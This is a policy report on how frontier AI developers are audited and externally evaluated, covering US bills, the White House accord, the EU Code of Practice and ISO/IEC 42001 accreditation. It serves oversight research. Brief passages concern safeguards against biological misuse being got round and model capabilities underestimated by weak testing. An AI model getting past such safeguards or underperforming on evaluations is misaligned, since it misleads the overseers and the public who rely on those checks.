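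The bill does not define independence from the industry, so the strictness of the test would depend on the regulations. These must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and to audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. A very strict rule could exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models because they have worked for a developer, while a lenient one would do little to ensure independence. Under either rule, IVOs would depend on developers for their fees. Few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so losing one client could seriously harm an IVO. The section on IVOs does not repeat the rule that fees may not depend on results, though the Under Secretary could add it to the rules on conflicts of interest.

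The rules must include procedures for forming expert panels on specific catastrophic risks. These panels would advise the Under Secretary, who would decide whether to grant or revoke licences. A panel on biological weapons could, for example, assess whether an applicant's proposed tests would detect a dangerous capability. The bill does not specify who would sit on the panels.

### Subcontractors and the signed statement

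The rules on subcontracting could matter a great deal because few organisations have both AI expertise and audit experience. An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to a specialist organisation, which must meet the same obligations as the IVO for that work, including those on technical qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An applicant for an IVO licence names its intended subcontractors in its plan, which suggests that they would not need their own licences.

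The IVO that holds the licence remains fully responsible for the assessment and the report. This resolves a problem with the joint teams that Homewood and colleagues suggested, in which it can be unclear who is responsible for the result. An accounting firm could hold the licence and subcontract the testing to a nonprofit, but it would still be responsible if the testing was poor. It might therefore have to decide whether it knew enough about the testing to accept that responsibility.

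The IVO's "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" must sign each assessment report. The signer certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment and has no conflicts of interest, and that the work complied with the regulations.

The statement about qualifications is useful even though the IVO already has a licence, because the licence is general and assessments differ. An IVO licensed mainly on the strength of its cybersecurity team might take on a developer whose most worrying model is one that helps with biology. Its lead partner would have to consider whether the firm was qualified for that assessment before signing. The statement is still a self-assessment, so its value depends on whether anybody checks it. The Under Secretary can ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, and can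 order a further assessment to reproduce or validate the findings.

### Losing a licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan was materially misleading, that it had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, that it had lost its independence, that new technology had made its methods obsolete, or that it had failed to meet its obligations under the section.

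The remaining ground for revoking an IVO's licence is more unusual, because it depends on how the developer's models perform. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, even if no catastrophe has occurred.

To qualify for an exception, the IVO must prove that it identified the failure in a report and recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate. It must also prove that the failure occurred because the developer did not take those actions, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

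Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. In June, outside researchers find an easy way round them, and the Under Secretary concludes that the safeguards were never good enough. On the bill's wording, the exception does not apply because the IVO had not identified the problem, even though any competent assessor would have missed it too. A negligence claim against the IVO would fail because it took reasonable care, but it would still lose its licence.

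If the IVO had found the weakness in March and recommended a fix that would have worked, but the developer had ignored it, the IVO would keep its licence.

A third case shows a possible flaw in the drafting. The IVO misses the weakness in March, discovers it in May and tells the Under Secretary within seven days, as the bill requires. The developer fixes the problem at once. Although both have responded as they should, the exception does not seem to cover the IVO, because the models "have failed" to achieve acceptable mitigation for a time and the developer did not fail to implement anything. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted this result. The Under Secretary might be able to avoid it by declining to make the finding, but an IVO that had just discovered its own mistake might not want to rely on that.

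Fathom sees the link to results as a strength of the bill. It argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so the government should set one public standard, license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licenses of those whose work proves inadequate. Revocation would be one of the few risks a licensed IVO faced, because the bill would make it immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

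It may not work so neatly. An IVO could protect itself by recommending a fix for every weakness it could think of, which would make the important ones harder to identify. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to remove an IVO if there were only two or three, since its clients would have few alternatives. And a poor IVO could keep its licence for years if neither a disaster nor close outside scrutiny revealed that the mitigations were inadequate. To help Congress watch for some of these problems, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the industry.

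### State versions of the same idea

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, but the bill failed. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have judged applicants largely on their plans for keeping the risks of the models they certified at acceptable levels.

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly in what a developer would gain from verification. As introduced, SB 813 gave the developer of a certified model an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, so the certificate could have defeated a claim that would otherwise have succeeded. The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs contains no such defence. A developer could still offer a favourable report as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, but the court would decide how much weight to give it.

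A defence of this kind would give developers a strong reason to seek certification even if no law required it. It would also give them a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, whose certificate would protect them in court as well as a strict one's until the state removed the certifier. If the state designated a bad certifier, injured people would bear the consequences.

Connecticut's 2026 pilot is smaller and allows up to five approved IVOs. Unlike a failed or pending bill, a pilot could at least show whether credible organisations apply and what evidence of competence they can offer. Virginia has opted for a study instead of a pilot.

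The FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing and independent verification of catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The summary lists Illinois SB 315 among the laws this clause is aimed at. If the bill passed in this form, SB 315, the first American audit requirement for frontier developers, might never be enforced.

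### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest description of the accord, which sets out four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

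The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) described it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact that formalises industry self-regulation. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings.

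The accord sets no qualifications for an "auditor or evaluator", a term that seems to cover both accounting firms and organisations that test models. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Those standards might eventually cover auditors, but the companies that hire the auditors would write them.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes a White House statement that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

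These dates are in an awkward order, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor is supposed to assess. An auditor can usefully start by learning how the company works, but it cannot give a meaningful opinion on controls without standards to measure them against. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter.

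The phrase "monitor model safety" adds some confusion about the outsider's job. Under the September accord, the outsider is to assess whether the company's controls work, which is a governance audit, but monitoring model safety sounds more like continuous testing. A company could reasonably look for quite different firms depending on which description it followed.

The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, did not name an auditor for any of the six companies. Some of them already give embedded assessors access to their work, but the accord does not make clear whether such an arrangement would be enough.

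### "Who audits the AI auditors?"

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm. In a Fortune commentary, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but objected that it does not define who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

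Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The accord requires the auditor to be independent, and this firm arguably is not. But nobody is responsible for deciding whether an auditor is independent, so in practice the developer would decide unless its board or the press objected.

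She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". She also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. This fits the pattern in Homewood and colleagues' ratings.

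Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business and keep out some cheaper or newer competitors, including nonprofits that know a lot about frontier models but have never sought accreditation. This commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with her remedies. It matters less for her complaint about the missing definitions, which matches what reporters with no such interest found in the accord.

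Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from inside the trade, calls for rules on similar grounds and makes auditors' commercial interest explicit. It argues that a credible market protects the public and also protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not. The worry about undercutting is plausible. A thorough audit costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing, and the accord does not oblige a company to buy one if a cheaper audit satisfies its commitment.

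## Qualified external evaluators in the EU Code of Practice and AI Act

The EU's rules on external evaluators for frontier developers mostly concern testing models rather than auditing companies. They are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, but *AI Audits* notes that it contains no general requirement for external audits.

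### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes external evaluation the default. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must assess the model's systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model in addition to the signatory's own staff. A signatory must generally repeat the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, though it may reuse parts that are still appropriate.

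One of the two exceptions lets a signatory skip external evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the signatory must know of nothing else about it that would materially increase the risk. The signatory makes this judgement itself. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published, so outsiders may never have tested it either.

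The other exception covers a signatory that tries but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception addresses NetChoice's objection that the auditors do not exist, but it also creates a loophole. Suppose a developer publishes a call in March for evaluators of biological risk, ahead of a June release. Two groups apply. One lacks the security to handle a version of the model without safeguards. The other is well qualified but wants six weeks and a higher fee than the developer offered. The developer turns both down and releases the model on schedule without an external evaluation.

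It is unclear whether the exception would apply. The Code does not set a minimum fee or expressly require a signatory to delay a release until it finds an evaluator. However, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a request for six weeks is not unreasonable, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. The developer would have to justify the lack of an external evaluator in its Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable and goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases, so the AI Office might not see the justification until after the release.

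### Who counts as independent and qualified

Under the Code, an "independent external" person or organisation has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies to protect that freedom.

The Code's definition sets no threshold for financial dependence. It can hardly rule out every fee, since few organisations could test frontier models without payment. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer is probably independent, while one that earns 80% probably is not.

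To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the relevant risk, and be technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models;
- have appropriate information security protocols;
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The first condition is stricter than its counterpart in the Illinois law because under the Code the evaluator itself must have the expertise. An accounting firm with no record of testing models would probably fail it. The third condition depends partly on the developer, which could propose confidentiality terms that a critical evaluator would refuse to sign. None of the conditions requires auditing experience, and the Code does not require evaluators to carry insurance.

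The Code lists "indicative" qualifications for members of evaluation teams: a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. In a new field, a signatory can count equivalent experience from study or from work in a related one. These are examples of suitable backgrounds, and not every member has to meet them. A signatory may also accept an outside evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate.

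Under the Code, no authority approves evaluators in advance. The signatory chooses an evaluator and uses the qualification criteria to explain the choice in its Model Report. The AI Office can challenge the explanation but has no list of approved evaluators to check it against. The Model Report must also describe the access and resources the evaluators received, unless the signatory arranges for them to tell the AI Office directly. This information helps the AI Office judge the quality of the work.

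After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories publish their own criteria for selecting these evaluators. They generally cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the outsiders judge

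The evaluators test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. The signatory, not the evaluators, decides whether the overall risk is acceptable, and reports whether and how their input affected that decision.

A signatory must also obtain regular independent security reviews "as appropriate" if its internal expertise is inadequate. The signatory assesses its own expertise, so it might conclude that it needs no outside review. The three-part qualification test does not apply to security reviewers, though they too must be independent.

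The Code requires much less outside scrutiny of governance. At least once a year after release, a signatory has to assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, but its own staff can do both assessments. The Code mentions third-party auditors only among the people who might give the board assurance, "if available". A company could meet the Code's requirements on external evaluation without any outsider checking, for example, whether its risk committee meets.

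### How the requirement changed during drafting

The first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, was broad. It included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was more specific about both the testing duty and the evaluators.

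| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders assess before release | "Relevant parts" of the risk assessment | The model, through evaluations |
| When the duty applies | If the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk | By default, with two exceptions |
| Independence | "Sufficient levels" | No financial, operational or management dependence |
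| Recognition by the AI Office | Possible, and the developer then need not justify its choice | None |
| Security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, by an independent party, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Outside review of the whole framework | Encouraged | No specific encouragement |

The final Code is therefore stricter about when a developer needs an external evaluator, but it gives the evaluator less to assess and drops both recognition and accreditation.

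In the second draft, the drafters compromised by requiring external assessment only in certain cases. Developers had told them that there were still few evaluators, that external assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could in effect become a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters said the compromise fitted their reading of Recital 114 in the AI Act's preamble. They also made clear that a developer could disagree with an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement.

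The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, reversed part of this compromise (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). In it, developers commit to obtaining "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" unless the model is sufficiently safe (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the Code as a whole had become weaker since the first draft but welcomed this change because developers could less easily exempt themselves.

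Industry groups wanted the duty removed. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a law firm's note, reports that some of them called the external assessments "burdensome". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a mandatory external test goes beyond the Act, because Recital 114 allows either internal or external testing. It adds that few experts can assess these risks from outside, and that nobody has developed standards for judging whether those experts are ready. It also objects to listing credentials such as a PhD, because large companies use people with varied backgrounds. For example, researchers may design an evaluation and security engineers may run it.

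The drafters kept the duty but narrowed it from risk assessments to model evaluations. A risk assessment also covers how an attack might unfold, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. An evaluator can test a model thoroughly without assessing any of these. Unlike the second draft, the final chapter includes no explanation of its changes. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The industry's legal argument may have persuaded them, but they do not say so.

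Dropping official recognition also went against the advice of the think tank interface, which had called for the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators. The scheme was meant to make developers confident about sharing sensitive information with evaluators. It would also have given the AI Office something firmer to rely on than a developer's own explanation.

### Who has signed, and what they disclose

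By September 2025 the signatories of the Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *AI Audits*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to this section. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page by a participant in the drafting.

The public learns little about the evaluators these companies use. Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the Code does not expressly require it to name the evaluators.

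*Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, draws on a voluntary survey. It reports that Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators and lets them choose their methods, but the company's own experts review the outputs, rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. This leaves much of the judgement with the developer, though the Code does not clearly prohibit it. xAI said in its response that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers, so outsiders cannot check whether they were qualified or independent.

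### Experts appointed by the Commission

The Commission can also appoint independent experts itself to evaluate a general-purpose model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to conduct these evaluations to investigate systemic risks, or if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively (Article 68(2), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu).

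*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, adds detail on conflicts of interest. When the European Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Experts declare their interests, commit to confidentiality and suitable security, and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

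These rules could make it harder to appoint the most experienced evaluators. A group that tested a model for one developer in the spring would have to declare that recent contract if the Commission wanted it to examine another developer's model in the autumn. The regulation requires the Commission to consider the contract but does not automatically disqualify the group. The developer under examination may object, and the Commission can end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert fails the criteria.

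The Commission can establish a standing list of experts after a public call that sets the selection criteria. It can also appoint experts directly from the Act's scientific panel or select them through EU procurement procedures. A standing list would be the closest thing in the EU to advance approval of frontier evaluators, but it would cover only work for the Commission, and signatories to the Code would not have to choose their own evaluators from it.

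Appointed experts could get much better access than most outsiders. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and anything else the developer's employees can see. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the experts are doing.

Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The Commission can also fine developers that break the rules and, in urgent cases, temporarily keep a model off the market. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation by appointed experts, or any decision on what "adequately qualified" means in the Code. Guidance might eventually come from a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects policy documents,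 quotes the Commission's description of the taskforce.

### Notified bodies

The AI Act has a more conventional system of outside assessment for some "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Organisations called notified bodies check whether these systems meet the Act's requirements, and in some cases audit the provider's quality management. The Act lets providers of many other high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own systems.

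Article 31 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it subcontracts. It must carry liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability.

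Notified bodies do not audit frontier developers' governance. A notified body might assess a high-risk biometric system sold by a frontier developer, along with the quality management behind it, but not the company's framework for catastrophic risk. Still, EU legislators were willing to require advance approval for this kind of assessor. Before it can assess anyone, a would-be notified body must apply to a national authority and prove its competence with an accreditation certificate or other documents the authority can verify.

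## Standards for accrediting bodies that certify AI management

Nobody appears to accredit auditors of frontier AI frameworks yet. The closest existing practice is accrediting the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and processes through which a company governs AI). These bodies must meet two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including those for quality or information security. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against 42001.

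In India, applicants for accreditation start by filling in a checklist from NABCB, the national accreditation body. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces clauses from both standards, and applicants indicate where their own procedures meet them.

### What auditors must know and have done

42006 is much more specific about people than any of the American audit clauses. Each auditor must have:

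- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days, or three full audits, of supervised experience in auditing management systems within the past five years;
- up-to-date knowledge of AI systems and auditing.

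An accreditation body could check most of this list against a CV, but it couldn't check the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires that way. The list also combines the two kinds of experience that Homewood and colleagues mostly found in different firms. The AI requirements are weak, though. A year "related to AI systems" could be spent installing customer service chatbots, and all ten days of auditing could be quality management audits at a furniture factory.

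A team leader must also have taken part in every stage of at least three audits, under an experienced auditor who has done at least three against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have met that condition when the standard was new. For up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027, three audits against the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can count instead.

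Every auditor must understand AI concepts, the principles of auditing and the client's line of business, but other knowledge can be spread across the team. Together, the team must cover risk assessment, machine learning, software development and the technical area being audited, such as natural language processing in healthcare. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. An auditor of a frontier developer would have to do something similar after a failure.

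A team that lacks some expertise can bring in a technical expert, but 17021-1 does not let the expert act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany the expert during the audit. 42006 also forbids certification bodies to outsource this work, but they can contract individuals, including people employed elsewhere. A certification body could therefore sign up a METR researcher as an adviser but could not subcontract part of the audit to METR. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of an audit to such an organization.

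### Impartiality and the decision to certify

Under 17021-1, neither a certification body nor any other part of the same legal entity may offer management system consultancy. Under 42006, the body also may not advise its 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". These rules would clearly exclude a consultancy that helps a developer write its framework and then offers to audit it, a case that the Illinois wording leaves open. A large accounting firm would probably have to keep its certification business in a separate company from its consultants.

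The ban on advice extends to the audit itself. An auditor who finds a weakness may describe it but may not recommend a specific solution, because next year the auditor would be checking their own idea. The FRONTIER Act instead has IVOs recommend corrective action. An organisation doing both jobs for the same developer could have trouble complying with both sets of rules.

People at the certification body who did not carry out the audit must review whether the evidence is sufficient and decide whether to grant the certificate. The reviewer needs broadly the same knowledge and experience as the auditors, but the person who makes the final decision can know less if someone else did the review. Before certifying, the body must verify that the company has corrected any major failure to meet the standard. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the body cannot verify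 the correction of a major failure within six months, it must repeat the main part of the audit. None of the American laws and bills discussed earlier expressly requires a separate review of this kind before the auditor signs.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certification bodies to have insurance, or an alternative, in proportion to the revenue of the companies they audit. The cover must include personal injury, property damage and financial loss. A note limits the liability to breaches of organisational obligations under 42001 and excludes product liability, so the requirement would not guarantee compensation for everyone injured by a certified company's model.

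Under these rules, the company still chooses and pays its certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses this by requiring the body to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

### How long an audit takes

A first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documentation and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they check whether the management system works and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. Shorter surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and in the third year the company needs a full recertification.

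The time allowed for an audit depends mainly on how many people are involved in the AI life cycle. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, starts from a base time for that number of people and adjusts it for features of the organisation and its AI systems. *Calculating headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 audits*, by the accredited certification body Sensiba, gives figures that it attributes to 42006. The table shows some of them in auditor days (one auditor working for one day).

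| People in AI roles | AI producer | AI developer or provider | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An AI producer is responsible for the whole life cycle of an AI product, from design to deployment. A frontier developer would probably count as having several roles, because it builds models, sells access to them and uses them itself. Sensiba's figures stop at 175 people, far fewer than work on AI at the largest developers, so an audit of a whole company would presumably take longer. Even so, a team of three would finish 17.5 days of work in just over a week, and that total has to include writing the report. By comparison, the EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

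A company can reduce the headcount under audit by certifying only part of its operations. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this by requiring the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. However, the certification body has to judge what is significant, and its interest in keeping the client may lead it to accept a narrower scope.

### Who accredits for 42001

At least five national accreditation bodies have a programme for 42001 or have opened one to applicants. They are the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the US, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands, the Standards Council of Canada, and NABCB in India.

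ANAB has accredited at least five certification bodies. Schellman was the first, in 2024, according to its client IBM. Sensiba and Perry Johnson Registrars have also announced accreditations, and DQS (2026) and BSI (2026) announced theirs in February and March 2026. BSI, the British standards body, is also accredited by UKAS and RvA, and LRQA is accredited by UKAS. That makes six certification bodies, but the real number is probably higher, since ANAB's programme page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, gives no total.

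The page lists 42006 among ANAB's requirements but gives no deadline for bodies accredited before the standard came out. IAF (2025), the newsletter of the International Accreditation Forum, reports that the Standards Council of Canada used a draft of 42006 to accredit its first certification body and began moving that body to the final text after publication. New applicants must meet the final text from the start.

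The accreditation of AI management certifiers was slow. By July 2024 UKAS had six applicants for its pilot and hoped to begin assessing them that autumn, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reported the first accreditation, BSI's, in late November 2025. UKAS had a published management standard and experienced applicants. An accreditation scheme for frontier auditors would have no published standard and few applicants with a track record, so there is little time to set one up before the first Illinois audits in 2028.

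### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that its AI management system had been certified against ISO/IEC 42001, and called itself one of the first frontier developers to achieve this. Schellman, which ANAB had accredited, audited Anthropic and issued the certificate. Anthropic was therefore already Schellman's client when the firm's chief executive, Avani Desai, criticised the White House accord that Anthropic had signed.

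The announcement came about six months before the final version of 42006 was published. ANAB therefore cannot have used the final text when it first accredited Schellman, though it may have used a draft or its own rules. Later surveillance audits may have addressed any differences from the final text. On the usual three-year cycle, Anthropic will need recertification around January 2028.

Anthropic describes the scope of its certification only in broad terms. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" and mentions policies for ethical and secure deployment, testing and monitoring, transparency measures, and defined responsibilities. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's API, lists the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope. The certificate, which Anthropic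 offers through its Trust Center, and the accompanying "statement of applicability" define exactly what the certification covers. None of the public descriptions establishes whether it covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, or the company's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement says that the certification "builds on" that policy but does not say that Schellman audited it.

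OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists information security and privacy audits for its commercial products but not ISO/IEC 42001. The certificates named on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* cover similar subjects. Certification is voluntary and a company may see no commercial need for it, so the omission does not show that OpenAI manages AI risk worse than Anthropic.

IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite models in under three months, with no failures to meet the standard. It credits its mature governance, which may be right, but the same result would also be likely if any large company with thorough documentation could easily meet the standard. One certificate is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

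### How well the standards fit frontier AI

The competence clauses of 42006 do not require skill in testing models for dangerous capabilities. The closest requirement is that the team cover the client's "technical area", which combines a field of AI with an application. A certification body could reasonably decide that auditing a frontier developer requires someone who understands biological or cyber risk, and an accreditation assessor could challenge a body that decided otherwise. But the standard leaves the certification body to define the criteria, and its examples of applications are fraud detection, automated vehicles, healthcare and retail.

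Model security gets slightly more attention. The team must collectively know about information and data security "if applicable", with reference to ISO/IEC 27001. That knowledge helps the team check who can log in to which systems, but no one on the team has to know how a hostile intelligence service might steal a model's weights or whether the developer could stop it.

Suppose a developer's management system requires a test for biological capabilities before each release. The auditors find a written procedure, a responsible manager, test records and minutes showing that the board saw the results, all in order. However, the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task and no internet access, so it scored far below what a determined attacker could achieve with it. A specialist in capability testing would probably notice this, but an auditor with a year's experience of chatbots might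 not, and the developer could keep its certificate.

The certification audit covers practice as well as paperwork. Under 42006, one objective of the audit is to assess whether the management system is effective, and stage 2 includes checking whether the company follows its own procedures. If a developer put its whole frontier AI framework inside the certified scope, the audit would resemble the compliance review that Illinois will require. However, the auditors would have very few days for it, and 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The developer can also declare some information, such as source code, too sensitive to show the auditors. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit adequately without that information, and refuse to proceed if it cannot.

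One remedy would be to supplement the existing system with a scheme specific to frontier AI. IAF concluded from the Canadian pilot that 42001 is intentionally general and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria and rules on sampling. Forestry and food safety already have such schemes. 42006 allows for them by requiring certification bodies to apply any extra competence criteria in a scheme built on 42001. Someone with the right expertise would have to write the frontier AI scheme, which could, for example, require each audit team to include someone with three years' experience of capability testing and specify how many release decisions the auditors must examine.

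### The assurance levels proposed in "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate system for frontier developers, with audits that go well beyond a management system audit. These would cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would verify the developer's claims and judge its practices against its policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

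The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far to trust an audit. At AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. The proposal calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the developer. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the proposal includes research to make them so.

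The accounting profession's levels, limited and reasonable assurance, describe how likely the auditor's conclusion is to be wrong. AALs also describe how much of the company the auditor examined and what the auditor accepted without checking. An accountant could in principle give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as whether four quarterly reviews took place, without examining anything else that AAL-2 would require. If both sets of terms come into use, auditors will have to state in their reports which one they are using.

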